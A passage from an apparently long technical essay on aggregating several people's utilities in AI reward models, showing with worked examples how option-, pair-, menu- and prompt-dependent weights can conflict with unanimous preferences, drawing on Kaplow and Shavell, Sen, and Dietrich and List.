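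### How much weight has to move

If everyone prefers y to x, the score violates weak Pareto exactly when the reweighting term is negative and at least as large as the gain. (If the two are equal, the options tie, which weak Pareto also forbids.)

When the weights add up to one at every option, whatever weight one person loses, somebody else picks up. Let t be the total weight that changes hands. Let H be the average utility at x of the people who lose weight, counting each in proportion to the loss, and let L be the corresponding average for the people who gain weight. The reweighting term is then −t · (H − L), and the score contradicts the unanimous preference when

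t · (H − L) ≥ gain.

So a conflict can arise only if enough weight moves towards people who fare worse at x to cancel what everyone gains. In the trip, t is 0.8, H is 10 and L is 2. Both travellers gain 1, so the weighted gain is 1 whatever the weights, and a conflict needs t to be at least 1/(10 − 2), or 1/8. If Ana's weight fell only from 0.9 to 0.775, the plans would tie at 9.2, and any further fall would put X ahead.

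Swapping the two sets of weights produces no conflict for this pair, but it distorts the margin. X then scores 2.8 and Y scores 10.2. Y wins, as it should, but only 1 point of its 7.4-point lead comes from anybody being better off.

A developer may want a guarantee without working out who gains weight and who loses it. Let m be the smallest individual gain. The gain is a weighted average of the individual gains, so it is at least m. H − L cannot exceed the spread of utilities at x, meaning the highest minus the lowest. And t is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, since that sum counts every transfer twice. So y is certain to score higher than x if

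m > ½ · Σ |wᵢ(y) − wᵢ(x)| · (highest uᵢ(x) − lowest uᵢ(x)).

For the trip, m is 1 and the right side is 0.8 · 8 = 6.4, so the condition fails and the guarantee does not apply. Because there are only two people and they gain equally, this failure means there is a conflict. In larger groups, the condition can fail without a conflict. Suppose Cleo joins the trip with a utility of 9 at X and 10 at Y, and half of the total weight moves from Ana to Cleo while Ben keeps his 0.1. The right side is 0.5 · 8 = 4, so the condition still fails, but the reweighting term is only −0.5 because Cleo is almost as happy with X as Ana is. Y wins by 9.7 to 9.2.

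Decomposing the difference the other way gives the same guarantee with the spread measured at y, so a developer can use whichever spread is smaller. Either way, the guarantee allows only a small shift in weight when improvements are small. If utilities span 10 points, it covers a gain of one point for everyone only if less than a tenth of the weight moves, and a gain of 0.1 points only if less than a hundredth does. Two replies that the same model writes to the same prompt may well differ by less than 0.1 points for everyone.

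### Only constant weights are safe for all utilities

The guarantee depends on the utilities, which the developer may not know when choosing the weights. If utilities can take any values, only weights that are the same for every option always satisfy weak Pareto.

Suppose some person's weight differs between two options. Call the option where it is lower y and the other x, and let d be the size of the drop. Give this person a utility of M at x, give everyone else 0, and let everyone gain ε at y. If W is the total weight at y, then

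S(y) − S(x) = ε · W − d · M.

This is negative once M is greater than ε · W / d, even though everyone prefers y. So if anyone's weight differs between any two options, the Pareto principle fails for some set of utilities. Conversely, constant weights satisfy the principle as long as none is negative and at least one is positive, because the reweighting term is then zero and the gain is positive. The proof does not assume that the weights add up to one, and it uses no negative utilities.

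Suppose Ana's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.49, Ben's rises from 0.50 to 0.51, and each gains 1. If Ben's utility at x is 0, the score falls only when Ana's utility at x exceeds 100. Capping utilities doesn't prevent this, because the score can also fall when the gains are smaller. On a scale from 0 to 10, if Ana has 9 and Ben has 0 at x, and both gain 0.05, the same change in weights lowers the score from 4.5 to 4.46.

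A lower limit on the gain does help. If people or AI judges can give only whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, any improvement for everyone raises each person's rating by at least one point, so nobody can have rated x above 9. The spread at x is therefore at most 9, and no conflict is possible if less than a ninth of the weight moves. The protection is partly an illusion, though, because such a scale records smaller improvements as ties. The score may still rank y below x when everyone prefers y.

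The proof changes the utilities while holding the weights fixed, so it doesn't cover weights calculated from the utilities. For example, dividing each person's utility by its own square root makes the weights depend on the option, but the score is then the sum of the square roots of the utilities, which rises whenever everyone gains. The proof also doesn't rule out that option-dependent weights may respect unanimity for a particular list of plans and particular travellers, but the developer cannot know this from the weights alone.

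### Where zero lies

With fixed weights, adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves every comparison unchanged. With option-dependent weights, adding c to Ben's utility at both plans changes S(Y) − S(X) by (0.9 − 0.1) · c. If c is 8, Ben's utilities match Ana's, at 10 for X and 11 for Y, so the plans get those same scores. This removes the conflict, although Ben's preferences and the size of his gain haven't changed.

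Whether the score respects the travellers' agreement therefore depends on whether Ben really is 8 units worse off than Ana under X. Fixed weights only require a unit of gain to be comparable between people, but option-dependent weights also require *levels* to be comparable. This is a much stronger requirement on the data, and separate Bradley–Terry fits for Ana and Ben cannot meet it.

If the weights at each option add up to one, it is at least safe to add the same constant to everybody's utilities, since every score then rises by that constant. Without this normalisation, even a common shift can reverse the ranking. Suppose both travellers have a weight of 1 at X and 0.5 at Y, perhaps because a judge thinks that Y affects them less:

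| Zero point | Utilities at X | Utilities at Y | S(X) | S(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 and 2 | 11 and 3 | **12** | 7 |
| Ten units higher | 0 and −8 | 1 and −7 | −8 | **−3** |

Ana and Ben count equally in every cell. Only the total weight differs between the plans, and extra total weight raises a score when the weighted utilities have a positive sum and lowers it when the sum is negative. A developer who wants unnormalised weights therefore has to define zero utility, for instance as "as good as staying at home", and measure everyone's utilities from that point.

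### Kaplow and Shavell's general argument

A weighted sum is only one way to let something besides utility affect the ranking. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that every other way has the same problem. Under a welfarist rule, the assessment of an option depends only on the utilities people get from it. Under the non-welfarist rules they criticized, it also depends on something else, such as the principle that rewards should follow merit or that a punishment should fit the crime.

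The argument has three steps:

1. If a rule is not welfarist, there are two options, x and x′, that give every person the same utility but receive different scores. Say x scores higher.
2. Improve x′ by giving everyone a little more of some good that they all want. Everyone was indifferent between x and x′, so everyone now prefers the improved version of x′ to x.
3. If the score responds continuously to that good, a small enough improvement cannot close the gap. So x still scores higher than an option that everyone prefers.

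In the trip example, let X′ be a plan that gives Ana 10 and Ben 2, as X does, but goes to a destination Ben knows better, so that it gets Y's weights. X scores 9.2 and X′ scores 2.8. If a discount on X′ then gives each traveller one more unit of utility, the plan has the same utilities and weights as Y and scores 3.8. The assistant would still propose X if the discount raised both utilities by any amount less than 6.4. This limit is the reweighting term, which measures how large a benefit for everyone the weights can override.

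Continuity in a single good is a mild assumption for prices. For an assistant's replies, it is less obvious what the good would be, because text is discrete and a reply may have no slightly better version. The weighted-sum proof has a similar limit. It shows that some utilities produce a conflict, but not that any available reply provides those utilities.

The theorem allows people to be weighted by merit, as long as each person's weight is the same for every plan. According to Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Kaplow and Shavell accepted that a society within their framework could favour one person for his height or count another for less because she wants objectionable things. Such facts about a person can go into a fixed weight. Weights can override unanimity when they depend on how the person relates to each option, such as whether Ana knows a particular destination.

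### Can a rule be fair and still respect unanimity?

Chang disputes the word "any" in Kaplow and Shavell's title. He argues that their conclusion needs two further assumptions, continuity and a form of independence. According to Chang, some rules that violate one of these assumptions can give weight to fairness without ever overriding a unanimous preference.

The simplest such rule drops continuity. It ranks options by a welfarist principle, such as total utility, and uses fairness only to break ties. Two plans with the same utilities can then rank differently, so the rule is not welfarist. But if everyone prefers one plan, its total utility is higher and fairness doesn't affect their ranking. An obvious objection is that fairness counts for very little, because any difference in total utility, however small, outweighs it.

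Chang's own proposal gives fairness a larger role. Under it, everyone has a right to the fairest available option, which can be set aside only if everyone prefers another option, since they would then all agree to waive the right. Kaplow and Shavell objected that the tiniest saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone would rather have the saving.

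This proposal also violates independence, because the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Chang illustrates this with Amartya Sen's example of two people, P and L, and a book. P would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let L do so. L wants to read it, but would enjoy making P read it even more. Letting L read it is the fairest option, since it respects each person's wish about their own reading. But both would rather that P read it, so P reading it ranks first. If L cannot read the book at all, P has nothing to bargain over and can insist on his right not to read it, so nobody reading it ranks above P reading it. Kaplow and Shavell called such reversals absurd, but Chang thinks they should be expected when people can trade away their rights.

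Continuity would be harder to give up for a developer who wanted to use the tiebreaker than it is in philosophy, because a reward model outputs a single number. When total utility can vary continuously, no single number can rank options by total utility and break every tie by fairness. Adding a small fairness bonus to the total comes close, but the bonus can override unanimous gains smaller than itself. Whole-number ratings avoid this problem. If Ana and Ben both prefer a plan, its total rating is at least two points higher, so a fairness bonus that always stays between 0 and 1 cannot reverse their preference.

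Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a different objection in a comment with the same title as the original article. They accepted the result for a society with one given set of individual utility functions. But welfarism, as social choice theorists usually define it, also requires the ranking of utility combinations to be the same for every possible set of utility functions. A society could rank its own options purely by utility, using a formula that depends on other facts about that society. They argued that ruling this out requires stronger assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

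In a reply, again under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they had in mind apply within a single society. Someone who believes that punishments should fit the crime prefers a legal system in which they always do to one in which they never do, even if both systems give everyone the same utility. Such a person would not be satisfied if each society ranked its own options by utility alone, even if the formula differed between societies for reasons of justice.

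For option-dependent weights, Kaplow and Shavell have the stronger argument. The weights for X and Y differ within one decision, for the same two travellers with the same preferences, so the conflict arises even in the narrow case that both sides accept. The comment matters more for a developer who sets different weights for different populations but keeps them fixed within each, and nothing in the theorem counts against doing that. Weymark's *Conundrums for Nonconsequentialists* describes several single-profile theorems of this kind, in which principles based on more than consequences conflict with dominance criteria like Pareto's. Many of these theorems have a similar structure and method of proof.

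### What an optimiser does with the weights

A reward model's errors matter more once an assistant trains against it. Suppose one plan gives Ana 9 and Ben 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 6. The first plan scores 8.2, and the second scores 6 with any weights that add up to one. So the assistant learns to propose the first plan, which leaves Ben with almost nothing, even though the second has a higher total (12 rather than 10).

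This is not yet a violation of the Pareto principle, since Ana prefers the first plan. But it shows what the score rewards. When weights add up to one across n people, we can rewrite it as

S(x) = ū(x) + Σ (wᵢ(x) − 1/n) · (uᵢ(x) − ū(x)),

where ū(x) is the average utility at x. The second part is positive when satisfied people carry more weight than dissatisfied ones. The lopsided plan has an average of 5 and gets another 3.2 from this match between weight and satisfaction. In the original example, X gets 6 + 3.2 and Y gets 7 − 3.2. A system can therefore raise its score by making people better off, or by finding options at which the people who are already well off happen to count most.

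An optimiser will find such options even if the weights are unbiased. Suppose that among plans worth 9 to Ana and 1 to Ben, half have a weight of 0.9 on Ana and the other half have a weight of 0.9 on Ben. Their scores are 8.2 and 1.8, which average 5, so on average these plans score lower than the equal plan. But an optimiser picks the highest-scoring plan it can find. Among ten such plans with independent weights, the chance that at least one scores 8.2 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

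The search can also end in a plan that is worse for everyone than another available plan. A third plan might give Ana 9.5 and Ben 7, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. It would score 7.25, so the lopsided plan would still win with 8.2, even though the third plan is slightly better for Ana and far better for Ben.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy weakens this effect but does not remove it. At the optimum of the penalised objective, training multiplies the original odds of one reply against another by exp(score difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The score difference between X and Y is 5.4. If the original policy produced them equally often and β is 1, the trained policy produces X about 220 times as often as Y. If β is 10, it still produces X about 1.7 times as often. All of this is an inference from the formulas, and the size of the effect in a real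 system depends on which options the system can generate and how much their wording or content changes the weights.

A theorem from statistics suggests that option-dependent weights aren't needed to reach good compromises, at least for a system that can randomise, which weakens one possible reason to accept their risks. *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) presents the theorem, due to Abraham Wald, for decision rules whose expected loss depends on an unknown state of the world. The states correspond to the travellers. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. Under certain continuity and compactness conditions, every admissible rule minimises the average loss for some prior, which is a set of probabilities for the states. These probabilities act as fixed weights because they are the same for every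 rule being compared.

The proof separates two convex sets with a hyperplane, much like the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. For a finite list of plans and all the lotteries over them, the same argument implies that every efficient lottery is among the best for some fixed, nonnegative weights on Ana and Ben. Of the first two plans, the lopsided one is better if Ana's fixed weight is above 5/8, and the equal one is better if it is below. So if option-dependent weights select an efficient lottery, that lottery is also best, or tied for best, under some fixed weights.

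## Weights that vary with welfare, with the pair, with the menu or with the prompt

The proof that only constant weights are safe does not cover rules that calculate the weights from the utilities. It also does not cover weights that depend on the pair of options, the list of options on offer (the menu) or the user's prompt, since these rules apply the same weights to both options in any one comparison. Most of these rules respect unanimity within a single comparison but can fail, in different ways, over several comparisons.

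### Weights that favour the worse off

Suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever traveller is worse off and 0.3 to the other. Plan X (10 for Ana and 2 for Ben) scores 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · 10 = 4.4, and plan Y (11 and 3) scores 5.4. Economists call this a generalised Gini rule. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives each position a fixed weight, with the largest weight on the lowest utility.

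A person's weight can now differ between options. If one hotel gives Ana 4 and Ben 5, and another gives Ana 9 and Ben 6, Ana's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but the score still rises from 4.3 to 6.9. When everyone gains, the utility at every rank from lowest to highest rises, so the score rises. The reweighting term from the earlier split of a score difference is never negative here, because the rule puts the largest weights on the smallest utilities. This makes each option's score as low as those weights allow, so using another option's weights cannot lower it.

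The minimum rule puts all the weight on the lowest utility. Squintani (2020), in *EC9D3 Advanced Microeconomics, Part I*, presents a theorem for the case where levels of welfare can be compared between people but sizes of gains cannot. The minimum rule is then the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto, treats everyone alike and always favours narrowing the gap between two people by raising the lower and reducing the higher. The last condition is demanding because moving Ana from 10 to 3 and Ben from 2 to 2.1 must count as an improvement. The minimum rule also fails strong Pareto, since raising Ana from 10 to 11 while Ben stays at 2 leaves the score at 2.

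The Nash product multiplies the utilities instead. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) uses a weighted version, which raises each person's utility to the power of a budget Bᵢ before multiplying. Ranking options by this product is the same as ranking them by

Σ Bᵢ · log uᵢ.

If all utilities and budgets are positive, this sum rises with every utility, so it respects strong Pareto. A small gain counts in proportion to Bᵢ / uᵢ. Under X, with equal budgets, a small gain of the same size counts five times as much for Ben as for Ana.

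The Nash product ranks plans the same way whatever units we use for each person's utility. Plan V (7 for Ana and 4 for Ben) beats X by 28 to 20, and if we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, it still wins, by 280 to 200. But the ranking depends on where zero lies. If we add 8 to Ben's utility under both plans, X wins by 100 to 84. The rule fails when both utilities are negative. If both travellers are at −2, the product is 4, and if both are at −1, it is 1, so the rule picks the outcome they both like less.

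Several methods for training language models use rules of this kind, usually to combine objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than different people's preferences. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that a plain average can give the same score to a reply with one extremely low reward and a reply whose rewards are all slightly low. It transforms each reward before adding them, so that very low rewards count more and further gains in high rewards count less. The sum still satisfies the Pareto principle as long as each transformed reward always rises with the original.

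*Projection Optimization* (2025) uses weighted p-norms, which include the weighted sum, and notes that they give Pareto-optimal results for positive rewards. Shapira, Xiong and Singh explain in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that nonlinear rules are computationally demanding because changing their parameters normally requires retraining. Their method replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of subproblems that each use a weighted sum.

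*GTAlign* (2025) gave the user and the language model a welfare score each, and compared training on a weighted product of the two scores with training on a linear combination of them or on either score alone. The product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks, and did better on measures of Pareto dominance in most settings. The product and the linear combination each increase whenever both scores increase, so the formulas don't explain the product's advantage over the linear combination on Pareto dominance. That advantage probably has more to do with which replies training found under each reward.

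### The soft minimum and a faulty version of it

A developer might prefer a smooth version of the minimum rule, in which weight shifts gradually towards people with low utilities. One tempting formula is an average with weights proportional to exp(−u):

A = Σ uᵢ · exp(−uᵢ) / Σ exp(−uᵢ).

This average violates weak Pareto. Compare an option that gives Ana 0 and Ben 5 with one that gives them 0.001 and 6:

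| Utilities | Ben's weight | Weighted average A | Soft minimum L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0.0067 | **0.033** | −0.0067 |
| 0.001 and 6 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | **−0.0015** |

Both people are better off in the second row, but the average A is less than half as large. Almost all of A comes from Ben's utility multiplied by his small weight, which shrinks faster than his utility grows. In general, raising one person's utility lowers A once that utility is more than one unit above A. If Ana stays at 0, A rises until Ben reaches about 1.28 and then falls, so training on A would favour replies that leave Ben near 1.28 over replies that leave him at 6.

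The last column uses the log-sum-exp formula,

L = −log Σ exp(−uᵢ),

which also stays close to the lowest utility when one person is much worse off than the rest. Raising any utility shrinks one of the exponentials, which lowers the sum and raises L, so it satisfies strong Pareto. The weights from the average reappear here as weights on *gains*: if someone gains a small amount, L rises by that amount multiplied by the person's weight.

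The two formulas differ by a single term. If wᵢ are the normalised weights, then

A = L − Σ wᵢ · log wᵢ.

The extra term is the entropy of the weights, which is larger when they are more evenly spread. Between the two rows of the table, L rises by 0.005, but the entropy falls by 0.023 because the weights become more concentrated, so A falls. The soft minimum suits someone who thinks that gains matter more to people who have less. The average applies the same weights to whole levels of utility, so it penalises an option for leaving one person far better off than another.

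### Weights set for each pair

Another approach is to choose weights for each comparison. Let wᵢ(x,y) be person i's weight when the rule compares x with y. The rule puts x above y if

Σ wᵢ(x,y) · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0.

If everyone prefers x, no term is negative, and at least one is positive as long as somebody has weight. So a rule with pairwise weights respects every unanimous preference, however much the weights change from pair to pair, but it can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Option-dependent weights always produce a consistent ranking, because each option gets one score, but they can override a unanimous preference.

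The best-known example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his example, which Chang also uses, Lewd (L) and Prude (P) disagree about who should read a book. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it.

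We can express a right as full weight on one pair. Lewd decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and Prude decides between nobody reading it and reading it himself. Give each person's favourite outcome a utility of 2, the next 1 and the worst 0:

| Comparison | Who has the weight | Lewd's difference | Prude's difference | Higher-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads, or nobody does | Lewd | +1 | −2 | Lewd reads |
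| Nobody reads, or Prude does | Prude | −2 | +1 | Nobody reads |
| Prude reads, or Lewd does | Either or both | +1 | +1 | Prude reads |

The result is a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Each person's differences add up to zero over the three comparisons, so with fixed weights the three weighted differences would also add up to zero and could not all be positive. Giving Lewd's +1 and Prude's +1 full weight and ignoring each −2 makes the cycle possible.

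The weights don't have to be this extreme to produce a cycle. Suppose a sushi bar gives Ana a utility of 5 and Ben 1, a bistro gives each of them 3.1, and a café gives each of them 3. If Ana has 0.9 of the weight when the sushi bar is compared with the bistro, the sushi bar wins by 1.5. If Ben has 0.9 of the weight when the sushi bar is compared with the café, the café wins by 1.6. Both people prefer the bistro to the café, so the sushi bar beats the bistro, the bistro beats the café, and the café beats the sushi bar. The same construction works whenever two pairs that share an option have different relative weights, because some trade-off between Ana's utility and Ben's then counts as a gain for one pair and a loss for the other. With three or more options, weights rule out cycles for all possible utilities only if they have the same proportions for every pair.

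If a reward model's training data gave Sen's three options one win and one loss each, the Bradley–Terry fit would score them equally and would not reflect the preference that Lewd and Prude share. The earlier example with four hotels had the same structure, because Ana and Ben each had full weight on the pairs that only they labelled.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to human feedback. In his example, annotators A and B judge three outputs about a political party:

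1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party's agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Annotator A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that individual rights put output 3 above output 1, and output 2 above output 3. But these rankings produce no conflict, because B's ranking agrees with both rights and with the annotators' only shared preference, for 3 over 1.

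The example works if B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, as someone who most dislikes evasive answers might. If A decides between 1 and 3 and B decides between 2 and 3, 3 ranks above 1 and 2 ranks above 3. Both annotators prefer 1 to 2, so the cycle returns.

Mishra concludes that human feedback cannot align one system with everybody's private values. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that no rule can protect both rights and unanimity for every set of preferences. Under many sets of preferences the two don't conflict, including the one in his printed example. Separate models may not remove the conflict where it does arise, because people can care about what others receive.

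Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, give a version of Sen's story in which Lewd and Prude each own a copy of the book. Lewd wants to read his and wants Prude to read too. Prude wants neither of them to read, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to know what is in the book. Each has the right to decide about his own copy, so Lewd reads and Prude doesn't. Yet both want Prude to read if Lewd does.

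### Experts with the last word

Dietrich and List extend the result from preferences to factual judgements, where the person with full weight is an expert. Their example is a committee that considers whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a threshold (a), whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming (if a, then b), and whether there will be global warming (b). Half the members are experts on the first question, and the other half are experts on the second:

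| | a | If a, then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on a | **True** | False | False |
| Experts on "if a, then b" | False | **True** | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

Each member's views are consistent. But if the committee follows its experts on their own questions and its unanimous view on b, it accepts a, accepts that a implies b, and rejects b.

The theorem applies when the questions are *connected*, meaning that for any two of them there is an answer to each and a set of further judgements that is consistent with either answer but not with both. In the example, the only further judgement is that b is false. Suppose one expert gives the first answer, another gives the second, and everybody accepts the further judgements. The committee must then accept both answers and the further judgements, which is inconsistent. So no rule can give two people the last word on different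 questions, respect unanimity and stay consistent for all possible opinions. The same holds for two groups of experts, even if a group gets its way only when all its members agree.

The committee can avoid the conflict if at least one member defers to the experts on every question outside that member's own field. It can then adopt all of that member's judgements, which are consistent, agree with every expert and include anything that is unanimous. If an expert on a had deferred, that expert would have accepted b, and the rejection of b would no longer have been unanimous. It also helps if someone takes no view that could clash with the experts' answers. Giving experts the last word only on unrelated questions would avoid the conflict too, but Dietrich and List think that realistic group decisions rarely allow this.

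Otherwise, the developer must overrule either the experts or the unanimous view. Applying expert weights only to pairs on which people disagree doesn't remove the conflict. Lewd and Prude disagree on both pairs covered by their rights, and those rights conflict with their shared preference only when we combine the three comparisons.

For rights over private matters, Dietrich and List regard the choice as a question of values. For expert rights, it also depends on which rule is more likely to find the truth. If each half of the committee is right about its own question 90% of the time, both are right at least 80% of the time, and b then follows even if every member rejects it. The 80% figure is only a starting point, because the unanimous rejection of b may be evidence that one group is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how competent the members are outside their own fields and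 whether they reached their views independently.

### Weights chosen afresh for each menu

Cycles cannot arise within a menu if the same weights apply to every option on it. A developer could therefore choose positive weights that seem fair for the whole menu and pick the option with the highest weighted sum. This choice is always efficient, because any option that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have had a higher sum.

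Choices from different menus may be inconsistent, however. Suppose option x gives Ana 3 and Ben 0, y gives them 0 and 2, and z gives them 0 and 1. When the menu contains only x and y, equal weights pick x. When z is added, the developer switches to weights of 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. The scores are then 0.6 for x, 1.6 for y and 0.8 for z, so y wins. Adding z changed the choice from x to y, even though z is no better than y for anyone.

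Relative utilitarianism can produce such reversals because its rescaling depends on the menu. But weights that change with the menu don't always cause inconsistency. For example, if the menu contains the options (1, 0) and (0, 1) and all lotteries over them, the Nash product of expected utilities is highest for a fair coin toss, which ties for best under equal weights. If the options are (4, 0) and (0, 1), the product is again highest for the fair toss, but the weights that support this choice are 0.2 and 0.8. The choices remain consistent because the product ranks all lotteries in one fixed order, and the weights follow from that order.

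Some training methods produce menu-dependent weights as a by-product. *CONCUR* (2026) describes GDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of replies to each prompt. GDPO standardises each component of the reward within the group, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then takes the weighted sum. A component with a declared weight w and a standard deviation d therefore has an effective weight of w / d, which depends on which replies were sampled.

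The components in *CONCUR* are objectives such as correctness and length, but the same arithmetic would apply if each component were one person's utility. With equal declared weights for Ana and Ben, x and y can swap places when only the third reply changes:

| Third reply in the group | Ana's effective weight | Ben's effective weight | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.15 | **0.42** |
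| (2, 0) | 0.65 | 0.87 | **0.30** | 0.06 |

In each row, the third reply is an inferior version of the winner, and the winner wins only because that reply is present. Unanimous preferences are respected within each group, since a component's effective weight is positive whenever the replies differ on it. But whether training pushes the system towards x or y depends partly on which other replies it generated at the time.

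### Weights that depend on the prompt

Weights can also differ between prompts but stay the same for all possible replies to a given prompt. This avoids reversals between menus, because any two replies to the same prompt are always compared using the same weights. It also respects unanimity within each prompt. But a problem arises when we add up what people get over several prompts.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant. Prompt A has two possible replies, worth (1, 0) and (0, 10) to them, and prompt B has two others, worth (0, 1) and (10, 0). The weights are 0.95 for Ana and 0.05 for Ben on prompt A, and the other way round on prompt B:

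| Prompt | Weights | Reply chosen | Its score | Reply rejected | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 and 0.05 | (1, 0) | 0.95 | (0, 10) | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 and 0.95 | (0, 1) | 0.95 | (10, 0) | 0.5 |

On prompt A, the assistant chooses a reply that gives Ana one unit more and Ben ten units less than the rejected reply. On prompt B, it does the same with Ana and Ben swapped. Each choice is efficient on its own, but together they give each person a total of 1, when the rejected replies would have given each of them 10.

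This cannot happen when the weights are the same for both prompts. Picking the reply with the highest weighted sum on each prompt then also maximizes the weighted sum of the totals, so no other combination of replies can be better for both people. When the weights vary, the possible loss depends on how much they differ. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on one prompt and the reverse on the other, the assistant gives up at most 1.5 units for one person to gain one unit for the other. It could still choose (1, 0) over (0, 1.4) and then (0, 1) over (1.4, 0), which leaves each person with 1 rather than 1.4.

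Rules that favour the worse off have the same weakness if a developer applies them one prompt at a time. Suppose one prompt offers a choice between (4, 4) and (1, 10), and another offers a choice between (4, 4) and (10, 1). The minimum rule, the Nash product, the soft minimum and the Gini rule with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 all choose (4, 4) both times. Each person gets 8 in total, but would have got 11 if the rule had chosen the unequal option both times. If chance determines which prompt comes next, this is the same conflict over lotteries as in Harsanyi's theorem, with prompts in place of coin tosses.

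Applying any of these rules to the *totals* avoids the problem. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies groups that decide several issues together in this way, and shows that maximising the Nash product satisfies or approximates three relaxed versions of proportionality, the idea that each person should get a fair share of what they could have had. On prompts A and B, maximising the Nash product would pick (10, 10), with a product of 100. But an assistant answers prompts as they arrive, so a developer would need to estimate in advance how often each kind of prompt will occur.

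Feedback can also contain too little information to identify the better combination. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, consider elections for several posts, which play the same role as prompts. Three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with two candidates, A and B, for each post. For each post, two of the three voters prefer A, so the A candidates win all three. But each voter is outvoted on the post they care about most. Suppose each voter gains 5 if their preferred candidate wins that post and 1 for each of the others. Then every voter gets 2 from this result, but would have got 5 if the B candidates had won all three posts.

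Benoît and Kornhauser prove that this is hard to avoid for any rule that fills each post using only the voters' rankings of its own candidates. With at least three posts and two candidates for each, or two posts and at least three candidates for one of them, the only such rule that is always efficient lets one voter decide everything. The theorem doesn't apply to fixed weights on utilities, because they use information about how much each post matters, which simple comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't contain. If the three voters were annotators and the posts were prompts, the Bradley–Terry fit would score A higher by log 2, or about 0.69 points, on every prompt.

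Standardising utilities within each prompt discards this information even when the developer has it. On prompt A, GDPO with equal declared weights would treat Ana's gain of 1 and Ben's gain of 10 as equally large, since each is that person's full range on the prompt. The two replies would tie in every group, and so would the replies to prompt B. If a policy began by choosing at random, training would favour neither reply, and Ana and Ben would each expect a total of 5.5 rather than 10.

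Weights can also vary to compensate people who have already lost a vote. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, analyse committees that vote on two unrelated projects. Members who voted with the winning side on the first project have a reduced weight on the second, while the losers keep a weight of 1. In their analysis, intermediate weights for the winners often give the best balance between raising total welfare and limiting strategic voting.

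Their example of five voters, four of whom gain from the first project, shows the strategic problem. One of these four gains only 0.1. If winners have a weight of 0.6 in the second vote, that voter could vote against the project, which would still pass by 3 to 2, and keep full weight for the second vote. Ordinary votes don't measure how much people care, so adjusting their weights may bring the outcome closer to the one with the highest total utility. This argument doesn't apply to a system that can already add up comparable utilities.

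Several methods for combining objectives let the weights depend on the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) trains a small network that reads the prompt and outputs nonnegative weights that add up to one, so a reply that is better on every objective gets a higher score. However, the paper warns that most of its objectives are biased towards long replies, and nonnegative weights pass this bias on to the score. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) argues that risky prompts need more weight on harmlessness, while safe prompts allow more weight on helpfulness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that training on one fixed set of weights loses welfare when the right weights vary by context.

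These arguments are compatible with fixed weights on *people*. The same harmlessness rating can stand for very different amounts of harm, so it is not a measure of utility. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If a full point on either scale is worth one unit of utility to the user, as it might be for a request for a poem, the first reply gives more utility, 1.5 units to 1.4. If a full point of harmlessness is worth ten units and a point of helpfulness is still worth one, as might be the case for a question about medicine doses, the second reply gives more, 9.5 units to 6.9. The weight on harmlessness differs between the two requests, but the user's own weight is 1 in both.

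## What a merit weight measures: competence, stakes, desert and acceptable motives

Positive fixed weights on people satisfy the Pareto principle whatever their basis, so a developer cannot use the principle alone to decide how much each person should count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives each person one welfare weight and cites Harsanyi's theorem for adding up the weighted utilities, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. A merit weight is based on some quality of the person, such as competence, a stake in the outcome or desert. Some of these qualities can vary with the option. Ana may know more about one destination than another, have more to lose from one plan, or behave better on one trip. If her weight varies in the same way, it can override a preference that everyone shares.

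### Competence on questions with a right answer

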